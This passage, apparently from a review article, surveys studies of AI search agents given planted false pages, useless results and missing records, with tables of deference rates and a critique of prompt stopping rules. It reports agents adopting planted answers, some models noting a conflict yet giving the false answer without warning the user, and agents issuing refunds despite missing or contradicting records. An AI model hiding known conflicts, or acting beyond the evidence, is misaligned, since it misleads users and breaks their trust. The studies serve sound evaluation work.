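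Shah and Ozgur had people attempt 50 of the questions, all from one world, using the same search tool, to check that the questions were answerable. People answered 98% correctly without the false article and 93% with it, so the questions were evidently solvable. These results are weak evidence of how much better people are than models, because the sample was small and people answered each question in both conditions. Some may have remembered an answer from the easier version.

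The false article was always the first result, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a false claim from the effect of its rank. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models treat a high rank as a sign of reliability, but they didn't test lower positions.

### When only the false page states an answer

Several pages state the true answer outright in the penalty question, but in *DRNOISE* only the false page states an answer outright, as in the earlier supplier question. Each of the 100 tasks has two sets of records, and an agent can work out the right answer from either set. The tasks include choosing a supplier, ranking candidates and adding up costs from a ledger.

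The table gives averages over three runs. The deference rate is how often an agent that answers a question correctly from clean sources switches to the planted false answer once it is added.

| Model | Correct without the false page | Correct with it | Deference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
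| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B lost the fewest points only because it had few correct answers to lose. Among the other models, performance on clean sources poorly predicted resistance to the false page. MiMo v2.5 and GPT-5.4 did equally well without it, but GPT-5.4 kept many more of its correct answers when it was present.

Yes-or-no questions could inflate the deference rate, since any wrong answer to them matches the planted one. But in the run the researchers examined most closely, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on at least 62 (87%) of the 71 other questions it had answered correctly.

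The effect also appeared with a different harness and a different search tool. In the MiroFlow harness, GPT-5.4 fell from 70% to 22% correct. With a search tool that matched keywords instead of meaning, it solved only 23 tasks on clean sources, and it switched to the false answer on all 23.

The researchers counted searches for GPT-5.4, again in a single run per condition. Searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, as mentioned earlier, and the share of tasks on which the agent retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45% to 16%. All 100 runs with the false page still retrieved at least one truthful record.

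Incomplete records only partly explain the wrong answers. Without the false page, GPT-5.4 got 81 tasks right but retrieved a complete set of records for only 45, so it often answered correctly without one. With the false page, it retrieved a complete set in 16 runs but still gave the false answer in at least 10 of them.

Something other than conflict may explain the fall in searches. Without the false page, no document states the answer, so the agent has to gather records until it can work the answer out. With the false page, it may find an apparent answer almost at once. A page stating the right answer might shorten the search just as much. To test this, the researchers would have to add such a page without the false one and count the searches. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that GPT-5.4 didn't search longer under this kind of conflict, but it doesn't show that conflict shortened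 the search.

### Why a larger budget may not help

The agents in *DRNOISE* stopped after four or five searches, well short of their limit of 100 rounds. *DRNOISE* proves a bound that shows why raising the limit might not help.

Suppose an agent has read the false claim about Orison Fabrication, the supplier from the earlier example. Refuting the claim takes *m* stages of evidence, such as finding Orison's supplier code, then its March shipments, then the late arrival. Before each search, the agent stops with probability at most *s*. Each search it does make completes at least one stage with probability at least *p*. With an unlimited budget, the probability that it finds the refutation before stopping is at least

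( (1 − *s*)*p* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*p*) )ᵐ

The expression inside the outer brackets is the chance of completing one stage before stopping, and the agent has to do this *m* times. For example, if *s* is 0.2, *p* is 0.5 and *m* is 3, the agent completes each stage with probability two-thirds and all three with probability 0.30. With a budget of ten searches, the probability of completing all three is 0.29, so removing the limit adds almost nothing, because extra budget can't help an agent that has already stopped. Halving *s* to 0.1 raises the probability without a limit from 0.30 to 0.55.

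Better queries don't fully solve the problem either. Even if every search completed a stage, an agent with a stopping probability of 0.2 would quit before reaching the refutation 49% of the time. The same agent could make no mistakes on clean sources if it stopped early only after seeing a direct answer.

These figures apply to an agent that only just meets the assumptions, and a real agent might do better. The researchers didn't estimate *s*, *p* or *m* for any model, so the bound shows how a capable agent could fail, but not how often this happens. The bound also covers only whether the agent finds the refutation, and an agent might find it and still give the false answer.

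### What helped GPT-5.4 resist the false answer

The researchers then changed one feature of the test at a time. The table gives GPT-5.4's results with the false claim present, each from a single run.

| Change | Right answers out of 100 | Deference rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 84.0% |
| General instruction to verify the answer | 28 | 69.1% |
| Instruction to check summaries against records | 67 | 19.8% |
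| Requirement to cite two supporting records | 64 | 21.0% |
| False claim in an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 | 82.7% |
| True answer also stated directly | 63 | 35.8% |
| All records supplied at once, without searching | 91 | 8.0% |

The general instruction was to check that the documents supported the answer and to keep searching instead of accepting the first plausible one. It more than doubled the number of right answers, but most answers were still wrong. This fits the result from Shah and Ozgur, whose prompt already included advice to compare sources.

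The next two instructions worked much better, partly because they were tailored to the false page. Both warned about summaries that state an answer directly and told the agent to follow the records if a summary contradicted them. An agent on the web doesn't know in advance which kind of document will be wrong, and the same advice would backfire if someone had falsified the records. Still, the recovery shows that GPT-5.4 could find and use the evidence with the search tool it had. The researchers don't report how many searches it made under these instructions, so it may have searched longer, trusted the summary less, or both.

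GPT-5.4 deferred less to the anonymous forum post than to the usual trade review, but the post was also hedged, and either feature could have made it less convincing. An official audit report was no more persuasive than the trade review, so the agent evidently didn't need a highly authoritative source before accepting a claim.

When the researchers supplied all the records at once, GPT-5.4 answered every question correctly without the false page and 91 correctly with it. Those 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 questions on which the false page had changed the searching agent's answer. So the model could reconcile the evidence on most of those 68 when it had all the records.

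The searching agent often failed even with a complete set of records, though, so having the evidence in the transcript was apparently not enough. Supplying everything at once provides both sets of records, but it also removes the unrelated documents that ordinary searches return, and the agent no longer has to connect details it retrieved several searches apart. The gap between 12 and 91 therefore shouldn't be attributed to early stopping alone.

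### Models that search longer

Some agents search longer as their evidence gets worse. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one short document for each query. Depending on the condition, the documents were all true, each false with probability 0.5, or all false. Other conditions kept the facts accurate but made the documents irrelevant or gave them an untrustworthy appearance, such as a sensational style and a disreputable web address.

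They tested GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, along with six systems built on small open models. Each system attempted 400 questions with a limit of 100 searches. The GPT systems generally searched more as the documents got worse, especially at high reasoning effort. Most of the other systems made few searches, and the number barely changed as the documents got worse. The table shows how often several systems used all 100 searches without answering.

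| System | All documents sound | Half false | All false | All irrelevant | All untrustworthy in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 32.0% | 53.0% | 63.5% | 70.0% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 2.0% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, high effort | 5.0% | 9.2% | 18.5% | 35.2% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, medium effort | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 1.5% |
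| Search-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |

The half-false condition most closely resembles a conflict between sources. The true documents are based on the same evidence and should agree, whereas the simulator writes each false one separately. An agent could therefore search repeatedly and look for the claim that recurs. GPT-5-mini at high effort reached the search limit much more often in this condition, which is the best sign in these experiments that conflicting evidence can lengthen a search.

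However, this test doesn't isolate the effect of contradiction. False documents replaced true ones, so the agent had less good evidence as well as more contradiction. All five systems also reached the limit more often with irrelevant documents than with false ones, although irrelevant documents don't contradict anything. The systems' longer searches may therefore partly reflect a general failure to find what they needed. Some false documents also contained glaring errors. One described Debussy as a 17th-century Baroque composer, which a model could detect as false from memory without comparing sources.

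Longer searches had mixed results. A rough benchmark for each system's accuracy in the half-false condition is the average of its accuracy with all-true and all-false documents. GPT-5-nano at high effort scored 67% against a benchmark of 51%, and GPT-5-mini at medium effort scored 68% against 56%. Search-R1, which changed its search depth little, scored 51% against 45%. The benchmark is rough because many questions require several facts, but the comparison suggests that the GPT systems got some benefit from comparing documents.

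Searching longer can leave an agent without an answer. When half the documents were false, GPT-5-mini at high effort gave a wrong answer only 4.8% of the time, but it was right only 40.8% of the time because more than half of its runs ended at the limit. At medium effort, it was right much more often, but also wrong more often (17.5%). Which effort level is better depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

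Some agents also changed their queries when the documents looked untrustworthy. The GPT systems and one open system, DR-Tulu, more often named a particular source or website, and slightly more often used terms such as "official". Counting searches would miss this increased effort to verify.

### Extra effort without a clear cause

*EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on investigations of real natural disasters. Each agent works with a collection of files, typically 34, such as weather records, satellite measurements and official reports. It can look through the files, read them and run calculations, but it can't search the web.

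The researchers ran GPT-5.5 on a small set of these tasks (apparently 20, judging by how the averages are rounded) and altered the evidence in several ways, including making a secondary source inconsistent with the rest.

| Condition | Tool calls per task | Files opened per task |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 12.75 | 11.30 |
| One secondary source made inconsistent | 15.50 | 12.55 |
| Units changed, with equivalent values | 15.45 | 13.25 |
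| One supporting file removed | 16.40 | 12.05 |
| Long text cut short | 15.10 | 12.75 |
| Irrelevant files added | 18.60 | 13.10 |
| Tools given more descriptive names | 17.25 | 12.25 |

These results give no sign that contradiction itself led GPT-5.5 to do more. Its runs were about a fifth longer with the inconsistent source than on the unaltered tasks, but a harmless change of units had almost the same effect (15.50 versus 15.45), and renaming the tools, which left the evidence untouched, had a larger one. Perhaps the unaltered runs happened to be unusually short.

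The inconsistent source lowered the overall score by 3.3 points on a 100-point scale, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 12.1 points to a rise of 3.0, so the effect on quality is also uncertain. Even a real increase in tool calls wouldn't necessarily mean more checking, because the count includes calculations as well as file reads.

### Why agents might not respond to conflict

The experiments disagree about whether effort rises or falls, but much of the pattern could be explained if agents simply search until something seems to answer the question. In the fictional penalty question, ordinary articles already contain an answer, so adding a false one wouldn't necessarily change how long agents search. In the supplier question, only the false page contains an answer, so adding it cuts the search short. Irrelevant documents contain no answer, which would explain why agents searched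 longer with them than with false ones.

This habit doesn't fully explain why GPT-5-mini searched longer when half its documents were false. The agent may have noticed that the documents disagreed. But many of the questions take several steps, and a false document can also lead an agent into fruitless searches. If a document names the wrong director for a film, the agent may look up that person's career and find nothing that fits the question.

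Another possibility is that agents often fail to notice conflicts, especially in *DRNOISE*, where an agent may have to combine several records before they contradict the false page. When *DRNOISE* added a direct statement of the true answer, GPT-5.4's deference rate fell from 84% to 36%, perhaps because two pages that name different answers are hard to overlook. The change also made the truth much easier to find, so the drop can't be attributed to noticing alone.

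Some failures are harder to explain this way. In the penalty example, the false article mentioned the $2.5 million figure and dismissed it, so an agent that read it had been told about the disagreement. In some runs on that question, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still answered $8.7 million. It may have noticed the conflict but judged it wrongly.

The *DRNOISE* researchers examined three failed runs in detail, chosen to illustrate different problems:

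- **Stopping too early:** GPT-5.4 had to find a code name. It stopped after two searches, before any record had ruled out the false answer. On clean sources it had made four searches and answered correctly.
- **Overlooking or dismissing a refutation:** the agent had to find a branch whose battery storage was online in June. It retrieved a record showing that the false candidate's battery was under maintenance, but chose that branch anyway after four searches. On clean sources it had made eight.
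- **Searching longer and still failing:** the agent had to find a supplier with three punctual shipments. By its seventh search, it had records showing that the right supplier qualified and that a shipment from the false one, due at 11:30, had arrived at 12:06. It made two more searches, retrieved the late arrival again and gave the false answer. On clean sources it had needed only five searches.

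The last run shows why a search count alone is a poor measure of how well an agent handles conflicting evidence. By that measure, the agent would seem to have responded well by checking more. But three selected runs can't show how common each problem is. A record may also appear in the transcript without the agent having understood its significance, and models can recognize bad evidence without acting on it.

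The evidence best supports early stopping as one major cause of failure, at least for GPT-5.4 when the false page offers the only direct answer. Misjudgment also matters, because the same model often failed even with a complete set of records. It is unclear how often agents notice a conflict. Researchers could learn more by asking an agent after each result whether its sources disagree and how likely each answer is. If its credence in the false answer stayed high, it would have had little reason to continue. The fault would lie in its stopping rule if it stopped even though that credence had fallen to about 50%. Some runs would need to omit these questions, because they might themselves prompt the agent to check.

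These results may not hold for newer models. Cui and colleagues tested the effect of an inconsistent source only on GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both scored higher than it in their main comparison. In that comparison, Claude Fable 5 averaged 13.5 tool calls per task and GPT-5.5 averaged 14.2, though they ran in different harnesses. A better agent may not need to search longer overall, and averages on ordinary tasks don't show whether it would search longer when sources conflict.

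## Recognising bad evidence and acting on it

In one of the failed *DRNOISE* runs, GPT-5.4 retrieved the record that refuted the false answer and gave that answer anyway. We can't tell why from the number of searches it ran, because an agent can go wrong at three points. It may misjudge a result, for example by missing that it is useless or contradicts another. It may judge the result correctly but be wrong about whether more searching will help. Or it may get both right and then fail to act accordingly. Better reading would fix the first problem and better estimates of the value of information would fix the second, but neither would fix the third.

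### A source that fails on schedule

Zhang and colleagues measured all three in their study of failing tools. Each question required facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs and had its own knowledge base of ten paragraphs, including those two. The agent could search the knowledge base, look up a keyword in the current article, or finish by answering, with a limit of eight actions.

The researchers ran each question on six schedules, swapping in a paragraph from another question whenever the source was meant to fail. The source always worked in one schedule, always failed in another, recovered after one, two or three failures in three more, and began to fail at the third result in the last. An agent that always gave up at the first useless result would do badly when the source recovers, and one that never gave up would waste its whole budget on a source that always fails.

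To record an agent's judgment, the researchers copied the conversation after each result and asked in the copy whether the result was useful or useless. The original conversation didn't include this exchange, so the question couldn't affect what the agent did next. In further copies, the researchers asked three of the models how likely they were to succeed by searching further and by answering immediately.

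### Stopping on evidence or by the clock

An agent that answers after five useless results may be reacting to the results or only to the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues separate the two with a time-matched contrast, which compares different histories at the same step. For example, suppose an agent has judged all five results useless in one history, but in another has judged the second useful and the last three useless. The contrast is the chance that it answers in the first history minus the chance in the second.

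| Agent's habit | Answers after five useless results | Answers when the second was useful | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers after five useless results in a row | 100% | 0% | +1 |
| Always answers after the fifth result | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Searches until its last permitted action | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Answers only if it has found something useful | 0% | 100% | −1 |

The published figure pools decisions made after three to six results. An agent that waits for five useless results doesn't stop after three or four, so even a simulated agent with this habit scores only +0.38. Subtracting the rate of answering after one or two failures from the rate after four or five would have been simpler but misleading, because a simulated agent that always answered on its sixth action, regardless of its results, scored +0.50 on that measure.

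An agent that has found something useful has a better reason to answer, so a negative contrast isn't necessarily a fault. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of each additional judgment that evidence was useless separately from the effect of earlier useful evidence. In the three smallest models, each such judgment lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Judgments, beliefs and actions

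The agents judged the failing source well. Every model with recorded judgments called the source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most of them also called a needed paragraph useful 77–98% of the time when they first retrieved it, so they weren't just calling everything useless. Qwen2.5-7B called a needed paragraph useful only 57% of the time.

The agents rarely acted on these judgments. After judging their evidence useless five times in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions. It got 114 of them right when the harness made it answer there, but when left alone it answered only one, incorrectly.

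Mistaken beliefs explain only part of this. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances if it kept searching, but Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances if it answered immediately. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 11% of decision points, and Llama-3.1-8B at 5%, even where their own estimates favored answering.

Continuing to search was less clearly irrational. The basic prompt mentioned neither the limit on actions nor that an unanswered question counted as wrong, and there was no penalty for each search. The theory of stopping implies that an agent is hard to fault for searching when nobody has told it what it loses by doing so.

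### Telling the agent more

The researchers then supplied the missing information in several forms. The table shows the time-matched contrast for the four open models under each condition.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Budget stated, with a countdown | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
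| Stopping rule stated | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Budget and price per call stated | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results shown | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Allowing Qwen3-8B to answer from memory made it stop too soon. When the source was going to recover after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Turning on reasoning mode had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B, which answered 47% of questions before seeing any real result when the source was going to recover after two failures.

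Telling the three smaller models their action budget led them to answer, but mostly on the last permitted action. With the budget doubled to 16 actions, they typically answered on the sixteenth instead of the eighth. They made about twice as many calls to the failing source and were no more accurate.

The stated rule told agents to answer from memory after five useless results in a row. Only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it, and only partly. Each call deducted 0.05 points, and a right answer earned 1 point. Waiting for the deadline is most clearly a mistake in this condition, yet the three smaller models still waited. Showing agents their running count didn't make them stop either, so merely losing track can't explain why they continued.

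Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, answered almost every question in the run with the price, and its success rate over the six schedules rose from 52% to 66%, compared with 61% under the enforced rule. Some of the gain came from fewer formatting failures. But the model's decision to stop still didn't depend on how long the source had been failing, so an agent can score well without responding to the evidence in the way the contrast measures.

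### Enforcing the rule

Under the enforced rule, once the agent has judged five results in a row useless, the harness removes every action except answering. This guarantees a positive contrast, so it is more informative to ask whether the agents did better. The table gives average success over the six schedules.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
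| Basic prompt | 19.2% | 26.3% | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Budget stated | 32.8% | 31.2% | 46.4% | 58.1% |
| Rule enforced | 23.7% | 32.8% | 47.4% | 57.2% |
| Both | 37.5% | 33.7% | 47.8% | 57.8% |

Enforcing the rule raised success for all four models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 gaining 9.7 points. Telling the models their budget worked about as well or better, but the number of calls they made then depended on the budget. With 16 actions allowed, the three smaller models averaged 12 to 14 calls to the permanently failing source when told their budget, and fewer than six under the enforced rule. The averages under the rule were almost the same with eight actions.

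Some of the improvement came simply from making agents answer. Zhang and colleagues also applied the rule to random judgments with the same share of "useless" verdicts, and using the agents' real judgments improved results by only 1.1 to 2.9 points over that. For Qwen2.5-7B, random judgments gave about three-quarters of the full gain. The choice of five also suits a source that either recovers after three failures or never recovers. When the source recovered only after five failures, the rule cut Qwen3-8B's success rate from 41% to 20%.

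Asking for a judgment after every result adds three to five model calls per question. For three of the four open models, the harness could avoid nearly all of these calls by searching the agent's written reasoning for phrases that dismissed a result. Success stayed within a point of the original rule's. This didn't work for Qwen2.5-7B, which seldom wrote its judgments down.

Claude Sonnet 5 was a partial exception to the general pattern. The researchers hadn't saved most of its individual judgments, so they compared how often it answered at the same step when a source had failed from the start and when it had begun failing at the third result. Without help, Sonnet was 12 points more likely to answer after the longer failure. The difference was between −3 and 0 points for the other unaided models, and between 8 and 19 points for the open models under the enforced rule. But Sonnet ran on only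 100 questions, and it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 where the enforced rule had stepped in. Enforcement raised its success on the permanently failing source from 40% to 51%. Newer models may respond to the evidence more fully.

### From useless results to contradictory ones

None of these experiments included conflicting evidence, which often calls for more searching rather than less. An agent that keeps searching regardless of what it reads would fail a test with useless results but appear to pass one with conflicting results.

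Contradictions are also harder to recognize than paragraphs about an unrelated topic. When the researchers used on-topic paragraphs that didn't contain the answer, the share that models called useless fell to between 76% and 97%. A contradiction that only becomes apparent across several documents, as in *DRNOISE*, can be even harder to recognize.

One variation came closer to testing escalating verification by giving the agents a second search tool that always worked. The prompt described it as slower and costlier than the first, but worth using when the first wasn't helpful. When the first tool always failed, Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, typically after a single useless result. Qwen2.5-7B had switched on 49% and Llama-3.1-8B on only 17%. So some models quickly turn to a better source when the prompt names one.

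The time-matched contrast could also test how agents respond to conflicting evidence. Researchers would compare runs that had read the same number of sources and check whether agents were more likely to search again when those sources disagreed. This would distinguish a reaction to disagreement from a habit of making a fixed number of searches per question.

### When a record rules out an action

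*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that change things, for example by issuing refunds. Before refunding a charge, an agent should check that the charge is a duplicate and eligible for a refund, and that the amount is right. The researchers took 43 tasks in which acting was correct and made one decisive record unavailable in each. For 22 of these tasks, they also made a version in which a record contradicted a condition for acting. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash.

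Contradicting a condition reduced the share of runs in which the agent acted by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points, so these agents clearly respond to contrary evidence. But in a second harness, DeepSeek still acted in 5 of 20 contradicted cases and GLM in 6 of 22. A few runs without an action ended in invalid output, so not every such run was a correct refusal.

When the record was withheld, the agents acted less often, by 37 to 45 percentage points, but they still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs that ended in an action, the agent had queried the affected tool. Average queries to that tool rose from 1.1 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, with smaller increases for the other two agents. Lin and colleagues can't tell whether each agent had noticed that the record was missing.

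In another version, the person making the request claimed to have checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. This made the agents less likely to act. DeepSeek acted in 6 of 43 runs instead of 23, GLM in 10 instead of 20 and Qwen in 6 instead of 23. The claim may have drawn the agents' attention to a gap they would otherwise have overlooked. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety had little effect.

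The study also separates judging an action from carrying out a task. Three combinations of model and harness judged a proposed action correctly in at least 95% of 100 tasks when given all the evidence. When they had to gather the evidence and act, they succeeded in 28% to 52% of the same tasks. Much of that gap probably comes from having to gather evidence and construct the action. When both settings supplied the proposed action, the gap was 5 to 13 percentage points in six of eight combinations, 22 in another, and reversed in the last.

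### Mentioning a conflict and adopting the error

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by altering what their tools returned. In the web search test, another model rewrote the results to give a plausible false answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The agents gave the false answer in 68% of runs in which they saw it. The figure was 56% on questions they had answered correctly without searching. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did better on a smaller set, but still gave up 33% to 40% of their correct answers.

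The researchers removed the true answer from the altered results, so the conflict was between the results and the model's memory, and more searching couldn't settle it. Trusting the results is reasonable for facts that change, but models also abandoned 54% of their correct answers about facts that don't, which is harder to defend. All 14 models had correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered results.

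Some agents noticed a conflict but still gave the false answer. Two Qwen3 models, whose full reasoning is available, mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of the search runs in which they adopted the false answer. Only one of those 1,401 adopted answers came with a warning to the user. In a similar test with a calculator tool that returned wrong numbers, the two models mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of the runs in which they adopted the wrong number, and in most of them they wrote down the correct result before reporting the wrong one.

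These percentages cover only runs that ended in the false answer. They exclude runs where the agent noticed the conflict and kept the right answer, so they don't measure how often noticing fails to help. They do show that failure to notice can't explain all of the errors.

Nearly every model also made more calls when the calculator was wrong, which looks like an attempt to verify its results. But the tool distorted every number in a problem by the same factor, so repeating a calculation gave the same wrong result. An agent could have exposed the fault by using the tool to calculate 2 + 2.

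When Yang and colleagues instructed six models to verify conflicting results through further tool use, the rate at which the models adopted false results fell from 40% to 30% with the calculator, but only from 75% to 70% with search. Training three open models to prefer resisting a false result over adopting it lowered that rate by 1 to 5 percentage points in search.

### Finding, opening, accepting and delivering a correction

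An agent can also fail before or after it weighs the evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* began each conversation with a wrong answer the model had previously given, then tested at which step the model failed to correct it. The search experiment tested two agents, built on the small open models Nemotron and Qwen3.5, on about 25 difficult questions. The table covers runs with the wrong answer in the conversation.

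| Intervention and outcome | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None: a page with the answer appeared in the results | 31% | 44% |
| None: agent opened a decisive source | 8% | 32% |
| Page with the answer placed first: agent opened a decisive source | 46% | 36% |
| Decisive passage supplied at the start: agent answered correctly | 9 of 26 | 21 of 25 |

The first obstacle was often finding the page that contained the answer, and agents didn't always open that page even when it ranked first. In a separate test, increasing the number of results per search from five to 20 raised the share of answer pages that agents found by 8.6 points, but accuracy hardly changed.

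To test whether models accept corrections, the study gave four of them passages that contained the correct answer, but no search tool. When the conversation also included a confident wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%, while the other three models lost at most two percentage points. When a user insisted on the wrong answer and asked for confirmation, Nemotron's accuracy fell to 40%. So most of the models accepted the correction in the passages, but Nemotron often didn't.

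Nemotron also had trouble answering. It began 51 runs with the decisive passage, some with the earlier wrong answer and some without it. In 19 of these runs, it searched until it reached its limit and then returned nothing. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were right. An agent should search less when it already has what it needs, and Qwen3.5 did, making about half as many searches with the passage as without it.

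### Why the findings differ

Agents may tend to follow whatever text most directly tells them what to do or say, which would explain much of the pattern. They usually don't issue a refund when a record rules it out, and they usually correct an earlier mistake when a passage contains the answer. The same tendency leads them to make errors when the direct statement is false, as with the altered search results and the planted page in *DRNOISE*.

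Useless results and missing records contain no such statement, so the agent has to infer something from an absence and change course. Many agents continued as before, either searching a dead source or issuing a refund. This would also explain why the requester's claim mattered so much, since the requester stated that the record was missing. Nemotron is an exception because it often kept to an earlier claim even when a passage contradicted it.

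When two sources conflict, the agent sees two direct statements. An agent with this tendency might pick one of them, since neither page contains an instruction to look for a third. None of the four studies can confirm this, because none gave a search agent two disagreeing sources and recorded its judgment, beliefs and next action together.

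## Stopping rules written into prompts and software

Developers can influence when an agent stops searching by putting a rule in its prompt or adding software that makes the decision. Most published rules deal with missing evidence, low relevance or low confidence, and few deal with disagreement between sources. One exception is a sample rule in OpenAI's 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5, under which the agent stops once about 70% of the top results agree. If the results conflict, the agent runs one more batch of searches and then proceeds.

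### The 70% rule

The rule is broadly right to end the search when the evidence agrees and extend it when the evidence conflicts. Running a batch also avoids the earlier problem of looking only one step ahead. The cap of one extra round keeps the agent from searching forever when nothing new is available.

The rule's weakness is that it uses a percentage, when only the size of the lead matters if sources are independent and equally reliable. The table applies the rule to the *Prison Break* question, again with sources that are right 80% of the time.

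| Split between the dates | Share for the leading date | What the agent does under the rule | Credence in the leading date | Value of three more sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 67% | Stops | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| 5 to 5 | 50% | Runs one more batch | 0.50 | 0.396 |
| 6 to 4 | 60% | Runs one more batch | 0.94 | 0.023 |
| 7 to 3 | 70% | Stops | 0.996 | 0 |

The agent stops at two to one and continues at six to four, although in the second case it has better evidence and less to gain from another batch. The two cases differ less if the agent doesn't know how reliable its sources are. In the earlier example, where the pages are either all 90% reliable or all 60% reliable, its credence is 0.68 at two to one and 0.70 at six to four. This still doesn't justify treating the first split as agreement and the second as conflict.

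One extra round can also be too little. After a five-to-five tie, a batch of three splits two to one 48% of the time, which leaves credence at only 0.80. A further batch would then be worth 0.096, so the agent should run it if it costs less than that. In other cases even one extra round is unnecessary, because the Toyota dates needed closer reading and more searching won't settle a difference of opinion.

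Echoes cause a more serious error. Suppose seven of ten results copy one page that gives April 4, and the other three independently give May 30. The agent would stop and answer April 4, even though the independent evidence favors May 30 by 16 to 1. The rule also fails on the *DRNOISE* supplier question, where only the false page names a supplier, so the agent sees no conflict to investigate.

### How OpenAI's advice changed

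OpenAI offered stronger persistence instructions for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* recommends adding a ready-made "research mode" instruction to the prompt for research tasks, along with a persistence instruction if the agent already uses retrieval tools. According to *OpenAI Publishes Official Prompt Guidance for GPT-5.4*, the persistence instruction is not to stop early when another tool call is likely to materially improve the result.

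Histre's *Prompt guidance for GPT-5.4*, a saved passage from OpenAI's guide, instructs the model to list three to six sub-questions, search for each and follow one or two further leads. The model should then resolve contradictions and write the answer, stopping only when more searching is unlikely to change the conclusion.

That last condition is close to the theory, in which information has value only if it could change the decision, but it leaves out the stakes. Even a 5% chance of correcting an error can justify a search if the error would be very serious. The condition also depends on the model's confidence, so an agent that is 90% sure of a planted answer will expect more searching to change nothing and will stop. And because the model resolves contradictions while writing, after it has searched, it might choose between the conflicting sources when it should look for another one.

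OpenAI moved toward economy with the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* describes "retrieval budgets", which it defines as stopping rules for search. In the sample budget for ordinary questions, the model starts with one broad search and answers if the top results contain enough support that it can cite. It searches again only if:

- the results don't answer the core question
- a required fact, date, source or similar detail is missing
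- the user asked for a comparison or exhaustive coverage
- it has to read a particular document or record
- the answer would otherwise contain an important unsupported claim.

Conflicting evidence isn't on the list. If one result gives April 4 and another gives May 30, the agent still has an answer to the core question and a page to cite. The last condition doesn't clearly apply either, because one page can support a claim that another contradicts. The guide warns against putting economy ahead of correctness, and a careful model might take that as a reason to check. But OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* describes the model as literal and thorough in interpreting prompts, so the omission could affect whether it searches again.

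The budget is sensible for questions without visible conflict. A second ordinary source has no one-step value after the first, and OpenAI warns that higher reasoning effort can lead to unnecessary searching when stopping criteria are weak. A developer could keep the budget and add a sixth condition telling the agent to search again if credible sources give incompatible answers and another source could settle the matter. *DRNOISE* gives some reason to make this instruction specific, since telling GPT-5.4 to check summaries against records helped far more than generally asking it to verify.

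OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to remove instructions from their system prompts one group at a time, repeating their tests after each removal. It reports that leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut token use by 41–66%. This is reasonable advice, but if none of a developer's tests contain conflicting sources, an instruction about how to handle them will look useless and may be removed.

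GPT-5.6 can also write a program that makes many tool calls and returns only a condensed result. OpenAI recommends ordinary calls instead when each result may change the model's next decision. This applies to searches where sources conflict, because a program that collects twenty pages and returns only the most common date could hide the disagreement from the model.

OpenAI says in its advice on GPT-6 Astra that the model is more likely to ask the user a question when the reply could materially change the result, so it may stop when the user expects it to keep going. Asking the user helps with ambiguous questions but not with a disputed premiere date.

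Anthropic's guide to search counts, mentioned earlier, bases the number of searches on the type of question. An agent could follow it exactly and search just as long whether or not the first three pages it read agreed.

### Why a relevance score is not a stopping decision

Software outside the model can apply a stopping rule more consistently than a prompt can, but the rule must depend on something the software can measure. Search tools commonly rank results by relevance, so a simple controller might keep using sources until their relevance scores fall below a cutoff. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a cutoff can give the wrong answer when sources differ in cost.

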